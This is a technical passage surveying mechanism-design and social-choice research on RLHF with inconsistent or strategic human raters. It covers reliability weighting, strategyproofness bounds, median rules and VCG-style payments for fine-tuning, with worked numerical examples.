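Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply the model to DPO. They allow three labels (A is better, B is better, or a tie) and define a rater's reliability as the average chance of a correct report across the three. EM picks the preferred answer in each pair, and they drop pairs that it judges to be ties. Each remaining pair then gets a training weight that depends on how strongly the reliable raters agree. Let P be the share of total reliability on one side of the pair, leaving out raters who reported a tie, and H(P) the entropy, which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an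 even split. The weight is

½ (tanh((1 − H(P)) / λ) + 1)

where λ here sets how sharply the weight responds to agreement. In the example, Ana and Ben hold 83% of the reliability on a disputed pair. With λ at 1, the pair gets a weight of 0.67, compared with 0.54 if all three raters counted equally and 0.88 for a unanimous pair.

Huang and colleagues tested this on MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, reliability weighting raised DPO's length-adjusted win rate from 35.6% to 38.3% with an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. On a harder benchmark, the win rate rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, but with a different base model it fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. They also tried a second dataset that lacks rater identities, treating the position of each rating in the record as if it were a person. Those results can't support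 conclusions about individual raters. Even in MultiPref, the lowest reliability scores belonged mainly to people who had labelled very few pairs.

### The honest minority

Ana and Ben might be drivers and Cleo a cyclist, and the ten pairs might be about city traffic. Cleo would then have made no errors, but EM would still give her the same score as a careless rater who disagreed with the other two six times. Because that score is below one half, EM treats her click on A as weak evidence for B.

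Huang and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They write that the hidden label is a statistical device for combining conflicting judgements and isn't meant to force a single correct answer. But their formula still allows only one true label per comparison, and a rater who often disagrees with it loses influence. The low-income students who wanted their college chatbot to mention the Pell Grant would have received poor reliability scores for saying so. The benchmarks wouldn't show this loss because they measure general answer quality, not whether a minority got what it asked for. A strategic rater could get a good score by agreeing with the majority on pairs they don't care about.

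Trimming has the same defect, because the least probable labels under a fit to everyone's clicks will often be the minority's. More data of the same kind can't solve the problem, because a steering rater who imitates another reward function produces the same distribution of clicks as an honest rater who has it. Any rule that discounts the liar based on those clicks must discount the honest rater too. To tell them apart, the developer would need outside evidence, such as a later outcome or something the rater does when the model isn't learning from them. The developer can avoid having to tell them apart by changing the rule so that raters gain nothing by lying.

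### Paying people to read

Carelessness is also partly an incentive problem. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan (2025) treat effort and truthfulness together in a principal–agent model, like that of an employer who can't directly observe how hard an employee works. The rater chooses how much effort to put in as well as what to report.

A simple payment scheme shows why both decisions matter. Suppose a platform pays two raters whenever they agree on a pair. Reading both answers costs a rater 2 cents of effort, and a careful reader identifies the better answer 80% of the time. Two careful readers agree on 68% of pairs, while a careful reader and a guesser agree on half. So if one rater reads, the other raises the chance of payment by 18 percentage points by reading too, which is worth the effort once the payment exceeds about 11 cents. But two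 raters who always click on the first answer agree every time and spend no effort, so they earn more than two careful readers. However high the payment, neither gains by reading while the other keeps clicking on the first answer, and their labels carry no information about which answer is better.

Manyika and colleagues want a mechanism that rules out such uninformed equilibria, and they define two further properties, incentive compatibility and what they call effort competitiveness. They propose a framework named Acyclic Peer Agreement, which they hope to prove can satisfy all three.

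### Raters with no settled preference

Paying raters for effort assumes that careful reading produces an opinion worth having. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question this in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, drawing on sixty years of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about. They divide responses into four types: non-attitudes, which reflect no preference; constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems salient; artefacts of a confusing task; and genuine preferences. They would exclude or downweight non-attitudes, improve the questions that produce constructed preferences, fix the tasks that cause artefacts, and train on genuine preferences.

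To measure the problem, they used two datasets in which people scored individual items on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, they compared scores that the same person gave to nearly identical exchanges with a chatbot, and found differences of at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases. They then examined 44 of these in which the prompt, reply and model were identical. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view. One person had scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. The sample contained only ratings that had changed, so the 57% classed as non-attitudes is not an estimate for ratings in general. The classification also involved judgement about which kinds of content could support a real preference.

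In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of differently worded prompts with the same meaning and found differences of more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request worded differently.

Inconsistent raters also tended to judge prompts less harmful. The more consistent half gave ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half, and filtering out highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority's harm label for 18.6% of prompts. (The paper's abstract presents the 13 points as the effect of filtering, but removing one of two equal halves would move the overall average by only about half that much.)

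These flips show that the choice of raters matters, but not that the filtered labels are better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. A rater who gives every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent and rates everything as harmful, so how raters use the scale might explain part of the pattern. Such a rater could also be the least attentive person in the study. Ghafouri and colleagues respond to the general concern about inattention by noting that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks and varied with wording and content.

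Cleo passes their consistency filter if she gives the same pro-cycling answers whenever someone repeats the questions, although EM would lower her reliability weight. But a steering rater who sticks to a false set of preferences also passes the filter, and may look more consistent than an honest person who is still making up their mind.

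## Why truthful rules lose welfare

A developer who can't recognise false preferences in the data could instead choose a truthful (strategyproof) training rule. But Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a single model trained with such a rule on the clicks of k raters can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible social welfare, which is 1% with 100 raters. Collecting more clicks doesn't prevent this loss, because it would remain even if the clicks revealed every rater's stated preferences exactly.

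### Five raters and a compromise

Suppose five raters each belong to a different camp in the argument about driving charges. Each rater has a favourite answer, which they value at 1 and the other four value at almost nothing. All five also value a sixth answer, a balanced overview, at 0.99. The overview's total reward is 4.95, compared with about 1 for any of the favourites.

One truthful rule is to draw a rater at random and give that person their favourite. The drawn rater has no reason to lie, and nobody else's report matters. But the total reward is then about 1, or 20% of the overview's total. Each rater has a one-in-five chance of a reward of 1, for an expected reward of about 0.2, so all five would rather have the overview for certain.

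A developer who maximised total reported reward would pick the overview. If reports were limited to between 0 and 1, no single rater could profit from lying, because the overview would still win with a total of 3.96 if one of them called it worthless. But a strategyproof rule must remove the incentive to lie in every case, including close ones like the contest between detail and humour, where one rater's lie changed the winner. This requirement forces the rule to do badly in some cases, even where lying was never a threat.

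### The voting theorem behind the bound

The proof relies on a result about elections, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved it as part of a more general theorem about games, and Mark Satterthwaite proved it independently. It concerns rules that turn voters' rankings into a single winner without using chance. Any such rule has at least one of these properties:

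- Some voter can gain by misreporting.
- One voter is a dictator, who always gets their first choice among the possible outcomes.
- No more than two outcomes are possible.

Two outcomes are an exception because a majority vote between two answers is truthful. A false vote can only help the answer the voter likes less.

A short proof for two voters, Dana and Eli, shows why one of them must be a dictator. Suppose the rule is truthful and has at least three possible outcomes. Once Dana's ballot is fixed, the outcomes Eli can still bring about form his menu. Since the rule is truthful, an honest ballot must get Eli his favourite outcome on the menu.

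1. Dana's first choice is always on Eli's menu. Some pair of ballots makes it win, so if Eli casts his ballot from that pair, Dana can get her first choice by casting hers. Her honest ballot must then get it too, or she would gain by lying. It follows that an outcome wins whenever both voters rank it first.
2. The menu depends only on Dana's first choice. Suppose two ballots with X in first place gave Eli different menus, one with Z and one without. If Eli ranked Z first and X second, one ballot would lead to Z and the other to X. Dana would gain by replacing the ballot that leads to Z.
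3. If Dana ranks X first, the menu contains either X alone or every outcome. Suppose it contained X and Y but not Z, that Dana preferred Z to Y, and that Eli ranked Z first and Y second. Eli would get Y. If Dana falsely put Z first, Z would win, which she prefers.
4. The menu can't contain X alone when Dana ranks X first but every outcome when she ranks Y first. If her true order was Y, X, Z and Eli wanted Z, she would gain by claiming to want X most.

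Either Eli's menu always contains only Dana's first choice, which makes Dana the dictator, or it always contains everything, which makes Eli the dictator.

Gibbard's general theorem applies even when raters click on answers rather than submit rankings. It covers any rule that turns people's actions into an outcome without using chance and gives each person an action that is best whatever the others do, even if that action isn't honest. A platform therefore can't avoid the theorem by expecting everyone to exaggerate threefold and dividing their reported preferences by three.

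### From an election to a trained model

Kleine Buening and colleagues argue by contradiction. They suppose that some strategyproof training method always keeps the gap between its average reward and the best achievable below (k − 1)/k by a fixed margin. They then use this method to construct an election that cannot exist.

1. Take any election with k voters and m candidates. Turn each voter into a rater and each candidate into an answer with a feature of its own.
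2. Give each rater a reward of 1 for their first choice and 1 − δ for their second, where δ is a tiny number. The answer in place j, from third place down, gets δ(m − j). With five answers and δ at 0.01, the rewards are 1, 0.99, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.
3. Train the model on these raters' preferences and elect the answer it gives. Because the training method is strategyproof, so is the election.
4. Suppose the first voter were a dictator. Let that voter rank A first and B second, while everyone else ranks B first and A last. The model would give A, with a total reward of 1, although B has a total of k − δ. The average reward would fall short by almost (k − 1)/k, which breaks the promised margin. So no voter is a dictator.
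5. Suppose all the raters have the same ranking. The method must choose their first or second choice, because anything lower would give them almost nothing. With at least four answers, no fixed pair includes a top-two choice from every possible ranking, so at least three answers can win. (The paper states this condition as four raters, but the argument needs four answers.)

The election is truthful, has no dictator and has at least three possible winners, which contradicts the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

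This argument covers methods that always give the same answer for the same reward functions. But clicks are partly random, so the same honest raters could produce different models if they rated again. A method that learns from these clicks therefore gives raters a lottery over answers, even if the training itself is deterministic.

### When chance plays a role

*Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) shows that every truthful rule that combines rankings with chance is a random mixture of unilateral rules, under which only one voter's ballot counts, and duples, under which only two fixed outcomes are possible. *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard, 1978) extends the result to rules that let people express more than a ranking, such as how strongly they prefer one outcome to another, as long as everyone has finitely many strategies.

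To apply this to training, Kleine Buening and colleagues return to raters with private favourites and a shared second choice, and add many other answers that could have been the compromise. Each duple can give only two answers, so a mixture of duples can't give every possible compromise a high chance of being chosen. With 100 possible compromises, the duples give at least one of them a chance of no more than 2%. If that answer is the shared second choice, the model almost always writes some rater's private favourite.

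This step has a gap because a unilateral rule doesn't have to give the chosen rater their first choice, although Kleine Buening and colleagues describe the unilateral part of the mixture as dictatorial. For example, the developer could draw a rater at random and toss a coin between that person's top two answers. The rater still does best by answering honestly, and the overview now wins half the time. In the five-rater case, the expected total is about 2.98, or 60% of the best.

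Another truthful rule, due to Gibbard, draws two alternatives at random and holds a majority vote between them. With the six answers in the example, it achieves 47% of the best welfare. The table shows how the three rules perform in the original example and in a variant that suits each of them badly.

| Truthful rule | Share of best welfare in the example | Share in a less favourable case |
|---|---|---|
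| Give a randomly drawn rater their favourite | 20% | 20%, in the same case |
| Toss a coin between a drawn rater's top two | 60% | 20%, if each rater has two private favourites ranked above the overview |
| Hold a majority vote between two random answers | 47% | At most about 4%, if there are 94 more answers that nobody wants |

Longer lists of private favourites restore the bound for unilateral rules based on rankings. Suppose each of the five raters has 99 private favourites, all worth between 0.99 and 1, and ranks the overview 100th. Consider a rule that draws one rater and chooses an answer by its position on that rater's ballot. If the rule is truthful, it can't give a lower position a better chance than a higher one, because raters would move their favourites down. The overview therefore wins at most 1% of the time, and the expected total is at most about 1.04, or 21% of the best total.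 Averaging over the ways of naming the answers extends the argument to rules that favour particular answers.

Another gap, which is harder to close, is that Gibbard's 1978 theorem assumes finitely many strategies, while the raters in the training problem can imitate any of infinitely many reward functions. Kleine Buening and colleagues don't address this difference, so their argument is more complete for deterministic rules than for randomized ones.

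### Why the bound can't be higher

Random dictatorship, the rule that obeys a randomly drawn rater, always achieves at least 1/k of the best welfare if no reward is negative. Each rater likes their own favourite at least as much as the answer that is best for the group. Since each favourite has a 1/k chance of winning,

expected total ≥ (1/k) × sum of raters' rewards from their own favourites ≥ (1/k) × best total

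The calculation ignores any reward raters get from each other's favourites, so the rule usually does better than this. But no general argument can prove a guaranteed share above 1/k for truthful rules, because in the five-rater case the share gets arbitrarily close to a fifth as the overview's value approaches 1.

The guarantee fails if rewards can be negative. If each private favourite were worth −1 to the other four raters, its total would be −3. The fraction also depends on where zero lies, which can't be inferred from Bradley–Terry clicks. Adding 1 to every reward in the original example would leave the reward gaps, and therefore the clicks, unchanged, but raise a private favourite's share of the best total from 20% to 60%. The loss in average reward doesn't depend on where zero lies. It is 0.79 with or without the added 1, close to the theorem's limit of (k − 1)/k, which is 0.8 here.

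Random dictatorship is exactly truthful only if the developer can identify the drawn rater's favourite answer with certainty. When the number of clicks is limited, the rater can gain by exaggerating their preference, because more lopsided clicks help the developer identify their true favourite and make training less likely to pick the wrong answer.

### Objections to the premises

Everyone in the example shares one model. If the platform trained a separate model for each rater, all five could have their favourites, for a total of 5. This works for people who care only about the answers they get. But crowd workers may never use the model they train, and someone campaigning against driving charges cares about the answers other people get.

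The theorem also assumes that raters might rank the answers in any order. The proof makes every order possible by giving each answer its own feature, but real answers share features such as length and tone. If rewards depended linearly on only two features, raters could rank six answers in at most 30 of the 720 possible orders. Under some restrictions of this kind, a rule based on medians can be truthful while losing less welfare. The developer would still need to know that the restriction holds, and two features are very few for a language model's answers.

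A truthful rule must also make honesty each rater's best strategy whatever the others do. This may be stricter than a developer needs. The supporters of A who ranked B below C could gain only if they knew roughly how the others would vote, and a rater without that knowledge might reasonably answer honestly. A weaker standard would require only that honesty be best given what raters expect of each other. But the designer would then have to know those expectations, and some lies help even a rater who knows nothing about the others. In the lottery that Wojtowicz and colleagues used to describe pooled training, exaggerating helped a rater regardless of how anyone else clicked.

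The theorem also requires that lying never benefit a voter, even slightly. Gibbard discusses a rule called serial dictatorship, in which one voter narrows the choice to their favourites and the next voter's preferences break any tie. In the five-rater case, this rule would select the overview if each rater valued it exactly as much as their private favourite. If each rater preferred their private favourite by just 0.01, the rule would select the first rater's favourite, and the total would be 1 instead of almost 5.

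A developer could treat differences of up to 0.01 as ties and draw the order of the raters at random. Nobody could then gain more than 0.01 by lying, and the five raters would get the overview. But this helps only when raters value the compromise within 0.01 of their favourites. If the overview were worth 0.98, the rule would choose one rater's private favourite and achieve about 20% of the best welfare. Allowing a small gain from lying therefore doesn't remove the worst case for this rule, though it does for the median rule when the raters' preferences and the available models have the right structure.

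A designer could also avoid this problem by charging raters for their influence. A rater who gets a private favourite instead of the overview gains 0.01, while the other four lose almost 3.96 between them. A charge of even 1% of that loss would make the overview the better choice for every rater. Kleine Buening and colleagues exclude payments because they consider them impractical in many real applications. That seems right for ordinary users who choose between two replies, but less so for specialists the platform already pays.

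The 1/k figure is a worst case, as Kleine Buening and colleagues say in the published abstract. Suppose three of five raters want A, two want B, and each values only the answer they want. Random dictatorship then achieves an expected total of 2.6, or 87% of the best. If everyone has the same favourite, it achieves 100%. The loss depends more on the number of camps than on the number of raters. If 1,000 raters form five equal camps, each camp's favourite totals 200 and the overview totals 990, so random dictatorship achieves 20% of the best total rather than the worst-case 0.1%.

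But a large loss doesn't require especially unusual conditions. On a divisive political question, people in each camp may want the model to take their side and still find a balanced answer acceptable. If five raters each value the balanced answer at 0.6 rather than 0.99, its total welfare is 3, and obeying one rater achieves a third of that. The 1/k bound shows that no truthful rule can protect such compromises in every case, but it doesn't show how often real raters would lose them.

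### What repeated rounds change

In online training, each week's model still serves everyone, and the worst case can still occur. Online training with a single round is the same as the offline problem. If the five raters face the same answers every week, obeying a newly drawn rater each time still achieves a total of only about 1 per week.

The voting theorem assumes that raters can rank outcomes in any order, but this assumption can fail when raters choose models repeatedly. One could apply the theorem to a whole year of models by treating each sequence as a single outcome. But if raters add up their weekly rewards, they can't rank those sequences in every possible order. This allows rules outside Gibbard's two types, such as letting one rater choose in odd weeks and another in even weeks. That rule is truthful if the raters submit all their preferences at the start, but it doesn't fix the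 problem with the overview.

A platform could also use future influence in place of money, by giving each rater a fixed amount to use over the year. A rater who used some of it to push a private favourite this week would have less left for a question they care about more. This gives raters a reason to reveal how strongly they feel, but it doesn't make honesty the best strategy regardless of what others do, because the best time to use influence depends on when other raters use theirs.

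Honesty is harder to guarantee over repeated rounds because raters can respond to earlier ones. Suppose the platform follows the choice of one randomly drawn rater each week, and the five raters expect one another to name the overview as their favourite when drawn. Each then gets 0.99 a week, compared with an average of 0.2 if all were honest. A rater who names their private favourite instead gains 0.01 that week but, if the others stop cooperating, loses about 0.79 in each later week. All five can therefore do better by lying, provided there is no known final week and everyone can see which answer won, so random dictatorship is no longer strategyproof. The misreports raise total reward from 1 to 4.95 a week.

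## Medians, restricted preferences and payments

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to elections in which people may rank the outcomes in any order. If a developer can rule out some orders, a truthful rule no longer needs a dictator. Suppose the possible answers about driving charges differ only in slant, measured on a line from strong support for the charge (negative numbers) to strong support for drivers (positive numbers). Each rater has a favourite point and likes an answer less the further it lies from that point on either side. Economists call these preferences single-peaked. With three slants on offer, nobody ranks the middle one last, so only four of the six orders can occur.

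Under this restriction, choosing the median of the raters' favourites is a truthful rule. Kleine Buening and colleagues credit this result to the economist Hervé Moulin's *On Strategy-Proofness and Single Peakedness* (1980). Suppose three raters have favourites at −1, 0.2 and 1. If the developer used the mean, honest reports would give 0.07, and the third rater could move the result to exactly 1 by reporting 3.8. The median is 0.2 in both cases. The third rater could change it only by reporting a number below 0.2, which would move the result further from their favourite. Similarly, the first rater could change it only by reporting a number above 0.2, which would move it further from theirs. The middle rater already has their favourite.

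The argument works for any number of raters, as long as the median is always one of their reports. With an even number, the developer has to choose in advance whether to use the lower or the upper of the two middle reports, because averaging them would bring back the incentive to exaggerate.

### One median for each feature

Language models' answers differ in much more than slant, so Kleine Buening and colleagues take a separate median for each feature. They assume that a rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as detail and humour. Each rater has one parameter per feature, which is positive if they want more of it and negative if they want less. The method is called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate. It has five steps:

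1. Estimate each rater's parameters separately, by finding the values that make that rater's clicks most probable.
2. Build a confidence set around each estimate, containing the parameters that the clicks can't rule out. The set shrinks as the rater judges more pairs, and it stays wide for features in which those pairs hardly differed.
3. Pick one point from each rater's confidence set and take the median feature by feature. Doing this for every possible choice of points gives a set of possible medians.
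4. Score each model the developer could train by the lowest reward it gets under any of these medians.
5. Choose the model with the highest score.

Suppose the data are unlimited and the model can set each feature anywhere between −1 and 1 without affecting the others. The chosen model sets a feature to 1 if its median parameter is positive and to −1 if it is negative, so the raters in effect hold a majority vote on every feature. Exaggeration achieves nothing because only the sign of a parameter counts, and a rater who reports the opposite sign can only help the side they oppose. The method is therefore exactly strategyproof in this case.

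With limited data, raters have a small incentive to exaggerate. For example, a developer might correctly estimate three raters' parameters for a single feature at −1, 0.2 and 1, each with a margin of error of 0.3. As far as the developer knows, the middle rater's parameter, and therefore the median, could be anything from −0.1 to 0.5. Setting the feature to 1 risks a reward of −0.1 and setting it to −1 risks −0.5, so the cautious choice is 0. If the middle rater had clicked as though their parameter were 0.5, every possible median would have been positive, the model would have set the feature to 1, and the rater's true reward would have been 0.2 instead of 0.

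Only a rater with a weak preference needs this lie, because when the preference is strong, honest clicks are enough to keep the whole confidence set on one side of zero.

### How much a lie can gain

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rater's gain from misreporting satisfies

gain ≤ C κ √( (d + log(k/δ)) / n )

Here d is the number of features, k the number of raters, n the number of pairs each rater judges, and δ the chance that the guarantee fails. Quadrupling the number of comparisons per rater halves the bound. C is constant for a given range of rewards, but it grows quickly with that range. In the proof, it includes a factor of about 5 if rewards lie between −1 and 1, and about 150 if they lie between −5 and 5. When the gap between two rewards is large, a rater clicks the same way almost every time, so the clicks give little information about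 the exact parameters.

The remaining symbol, κ, measures how well the rater's pairs cover the models the developer might train:

κ = the largest value of √(zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z) over all models

where z lists the average amount of each feature in a model's answers. Σ is the average of xxᵀ over the rater's pairs, and x lists the differences in features between the two answers in a pair.

Suppose detail and humour each range from −1 to 1, and differences in one are independent of differences in the other. If the average squared difference between paired answers is 1 for both features, κ is √2, or about 1.4. If that average falls to 0.01 for humour alone, κ rises to about 10, and the rater would have to judge about 50 times as many pairs to get the same bound.

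Guarantees for training on a fixed dataset usually require the data to cover only the best model. A guarantee against lying requires the data to cover every model, because it must hold whatever the other raters report, and their reports could lead training to any model. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that if honesty only has to be approximately best when everyone else is honest, the data needs to cover only the model that honest reports would produce.

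A rater can't change κ in the offline setting because it depends on the pairs, not the clicks. In online training, a rater's clicks could influence how well later pairs reveal people's preferences. The theorem does not cover this influence.

### How much welfare the median loses

The other main bound concerns lost welfare, which is the best achievable average reward minus the average reward from the chosen model. If everyone answers honestly, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

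lost welfare ≤ C₁ √( d log(k/δ) / k ) + C₂ k κ* √( (d + log(k/δ)) / n )

C₁ and C₂ are constants, and κ* is the coverage measure for the welfare-maximising model alone, taken for the rater whose pairs cover that model worst. The first term accounts for the difference between the raters' median and their mean, and shrinks as more raters take part. The second accounts for errors in the estimates.

The second term grows with the number of raters. Ignoring the logarithm, if there are 100 raters instead of 10, each must judge 100 times as many pairs to keep this term the same, which means 1,000 times as many judgements in total. The factor k appears because the proof replaces the raters' true parameters with estimates one at a time and adds up all k possible changes in the median. This factor remains even if all the raters have the same reward function, and it may be an artefact of the proof,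 at least when there are few features. With a single feature, if every estimate is within 0.1 of the true value, the median of the estimates is within 0.1 of the true median, however many raters there are.

The first term has a more serious problem, because it can be false when tastes are lopsided. Suppose 60% of raters have a parameter of −1 for some feature and 40% have a parameter of 4. The median is −1 and the mean is 1. The method pushes the feature down to −1, which gives an average reward of −1, but pushing it up to 1 would give an average of 1. Recruiting more raters from the same population doesn't reduce the loss. The proof assumes that the median of a large sample is close to its mean, which is true of symmetric distributions but not of this one. In the published abstract, Kleine Buening and colleagues say that the method converges to the optimal model as the numbers of raters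 and samples increase, given suitable coverage. Convergence also requires the median and the mean to have the same sign on every feature that matters. The low-income students who needed to hear about the Pell Grant are like the 40%, and using the median would override their preferences, just as Borda counting did.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also argue that the welfare bound survives if raters exaggerate in their own interest, because exaggeration would keep the true signs and only make them easier to detect. In the example with parameters of −1, 0.2 and 1, the middle rater's exaggeration raises the average reward from 0 to 0.07. But if the true parameters were −1.2, 0.2 and 0.5, the same exaggeration would lower it from 0 to −0.17, because the median and the mean would have opposite signs.

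### When the features don't fill a box

These guarantees also depend on which average feature levels a model can achieve across its answers. The achievable combinations must form a box, or hyperrectangle, so that any achievable level of one feature is available together with any achievable level of the others.

This is how the method avoids the voting theorem. In the proof of the 1/k bound, each answer had its own feature, so a model that wrote one answer more often had to write the others less often. A box has no such trade-offs, so raters can decide each feature separately.

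The two answers from the earlier contest between detail and humour show what can go wrong without a box. Answer A has 0.5 of each feature, and answer B has 0.75 of detail and no humour. Suppose three raters have these parameters, and the developer knows them exactly if they are honest:

| Rater | Detail | Humour | Reward from A | Reward from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
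| 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.10 | 0 |

With honest reports, the median is 0.6 for detail and 0.4 for humour. A then scores 0.5 and B scores 0.45, so the method picks A. If rater 1 instead reports −1 for humour, the humour median drops to −0.2, A's score falls to 0.2, and the method picks B. Rater 1 gains 0.05, but total reward falls from 1.4 to 1.2.

Rater 1 likes humour but has to give up detail to get it. If the model could combine the two freely, it could write an answer with 0.75 of detail and 0.5 of humour. Rater 1 would then get a reward of 0.95 by being honest and only 0.75 by telling the same lie, which would remove the humour. Letting the model mix A and B at random doesn't help, because the mixtures lie on the line between those two answers, which doesn't pass through the combination of 0.75 detail and 0.5 humour.

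For language models, the assumption seems reasonable for a handful of broad style choices. A model can be formal or informal, with or without bullet points, and all four combinations exist. The assumption seems much less reasonable for a full description of an answer. A reply can't be both very short and very detailed, or take the drivers' side while giving each side equal space. A box with 20 features has more than a million corners, and for each corner there would have to be a model that reaches it. A developer can sometimes remove a trade-off by redefining the features, for example by replacing length and detail with length and detail per sentence. This works only if the new features describe everything the raters care about and the rewards are still weighted sums of them.

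The bounds also depend on the number of features. With 20 features, √(d/n) falls to 0.1 once each rater has judged 2,000 pairs, but with 4,000 features, each rater must judge 400,000. A developer could keep the number of features small by choosing them by hand, but raters could then express only the preferences the developer had thought of.

The method also lacks the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model, and adding one can bring back the incentive to exaggerate even with a box and unlimited data. Suppose raters' parameters for a feature are −1, 0.2 and 1, and the developer subtracts z²/2 from the score of a model that sets the feature to z. The best level of the feature then equals the median, 0.2, and the middle rater gets a reward of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. By claiming a parameter of 1, this rater raises the median and the feature to 1 and gets a reward of 0.2. This assumes the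 rater doesn't mind drift. If they dislike it at least a third as much as the developer does, claiming a parameter of 1 no longer benefits them, but a smaller exaggeration still does as long as they dislike drift less than the developer does.

Kleine Buening and colleagues extend their results from single answers to multi-step tasks, again with fixed data and linear rewards. Their preprint contains proofs but no experiments, and it leaves non-linear rewards and restricted classes of models to future work. Their guarantee covers only a rater who acts alone, so several raters may still gain by trading votes across features. On questions with a correct answer, a median also gives the most accurate rater no extra influence, so the median's regret can grow linearly with the number of rounds.

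### Charging for changes to the model

Payments can make honesty worthwhile without a box. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024, later revised) considers a provider that fine-tunes one model for several groups, such as departments of a company or hospitals in the same city. Each group reports its size and a reward model describing what its members want. The provider chooses the model that maximises the members' total reported reward, minus a penalty for differing from the starting model.

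Sun and colleagues require every reward to be non-negative and put all groups on a common scale, for example by setting each group's highest reward to 1. This stops a group from overstating how much it likes its favourite answer, but the group can still lie about the others. For example, a group whose true rewards for three answers are 1, 0.6 and 0.2 can report the last as 0, which makes the model write that answer less often. They prove that a lie of this kind benefits the group whatever the other groups report, provided the group's lowest true reward is above zero and it doesn't value all answers equally. For groups whose lowest reward is already zero, they derive a condition under which some other lie would benefit them, and argue that this condition usually holds.

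Their solution is a version of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment, which charges each participant for the loss they cause to everyone else:

payment = others' total if training leaves the group out − others' total if training includes the group

Both totals subtract the drift penalty. The second-price auction follows the same principle. When the person who bids 6 wins, the next-highest bidder misses out on an item worth 4 to them, so the winner pays 4.

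The earlier case with two raters, one who wants only detail and one who wants only humour, shows how the charge removes the incentive to lie. The figures here ignore the drift penalty and measure payments in the same units as reward. If both raters are honest, the model writes A. The detail rater pays nothing, because the humour rater would get 0.5 from A with or without them. If the detail rater claims to dislike humour, their reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, but they must pay the 0.5 that the humour rater loses, which leaves them with 0.25. Honest raters can also owe money. When both are honest, the humour rater pays 0.25, because without them the model would have written B, which is worth 0.25 more to the detail rater.

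The general argument takes two lines. After the payment, a group's net benefit is

(group's true reward + others' total with the group) − others' total without the group

The last term doesn't depend on what the group reports. If the group reports honestly, training maximises the part in brackets, so the group can't make it larger by misreporting its reward model or its size. Honest groups also never lose by taking part, because their net benefit is at least the reward they would have got from the model trained without them, which can't be negative.

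For common drift penalties, including KL divergence, Sun and colleagues prove that any other payment rule that makes honesty the best strategy under their training objective differs from this one only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report. Among such rules that never pay money to a group, theirs charges the least. A platform that hires its raters could add a fixed amount to the rule by paying each rater a flat fee and deducting the charge.

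The developer needn't measure rewards perfectly. If errors change each reported reward by at most ε, a group with w members can gain at most 2wε by lying about its preferences. With ten members and errors of up to 0.01, the limit is 0.2, while the group's total reward can be as high as 10.

Calculating the payments is also difficult in practice because each one depends on a model trained without the group in question. With five groups, the provider must train six models, and with 1,000 individual raters it would need 1,001. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The provider could use checkpoints saved during the main training run, which requires no extra training, but the group's report affects those checkpoints, so honest reporting is no longer guaranteed to be the group's best strategy. It could instead train the additional models only briefly, which preserves the incentive in theory,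 though the provider may owe money to some groups.

The payment rule also assumes that a rater's reward converts into money at a known rate. Bradley–Terry clicks don't reveal that rate, because they show how consistently someone prefers A to B, not how much they would pay for it. Suppose the detail rater would give up ten times as much money for a unit of reward as the platform assumes. The charge of 0.5 then costs them the equivalent of 0.05 units of reward, so lying leaves them with 0.70 instead of 0.50. This problem is hard to fix because the common scale for rewards prevents people from reporting that they care more than others. A campaigner against driving charges might well pay the fee and keep lying.

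### Misreports in a fine-tuned model

Sun and colleagues tested their payment rule with the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. In one experiment, a group that wanted harmless replies shared an assistant with a group that wanted humorous ones. In another, one group cared about the general quality of summaries of Reddit posts and the other about their faithfulness to the posts. A reward model represented each group's true preferences, and the group sizes were 3 and 7, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3.

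To save computation, they trained one model for each reward and blended the two in different proportions. The training rule then picked the best of these blends. They tested two kinds of lie. A group could overstate its size, which required no knowledge of the other group, or it could exaggerate its own reward and subtract some of the other group's, for example by reporting 1.5 times its own reward minus half of the other's. The second lie resembles the detail rater's false dislike of humour, and it requires the group to know what the other group wants.

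Without payments, both lies got the group a model it liked better. The required payments rose with the size of the lie, and honesty gave the highest net benefit in every case Sun and colleagues report.

The first finding is more informative because it shows that the incentive to lie extends beyond examples with two answers and two features, and that misreporting can benefit a rater when the outcome is an actual language model. The second finding follows from the proof whenever the rule picks the best model from a fixed list, so the experiment mainly confirms that the calculation works. No people took part, so the experiments can't show whether real groups would find these lies or respond to the charges.

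Sun and colleagues also charge each group only once, for a single training run. In weekly training, a charge based only on this week's model would leave out how this week's reports affect later models, so a rater who cared about those models could still gain by lying.

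## Learning from experts who want influence

A platform that trains every week can reward accurate raters without paying them, by giving them more weight in later rounds. The theory behind such schemes comes from forecasting, where experts report probabilities and events later show how accurate they were. These experts are weight-seeking, meaning that each wants more influence over the next forecast but doesn't care what the current one is.

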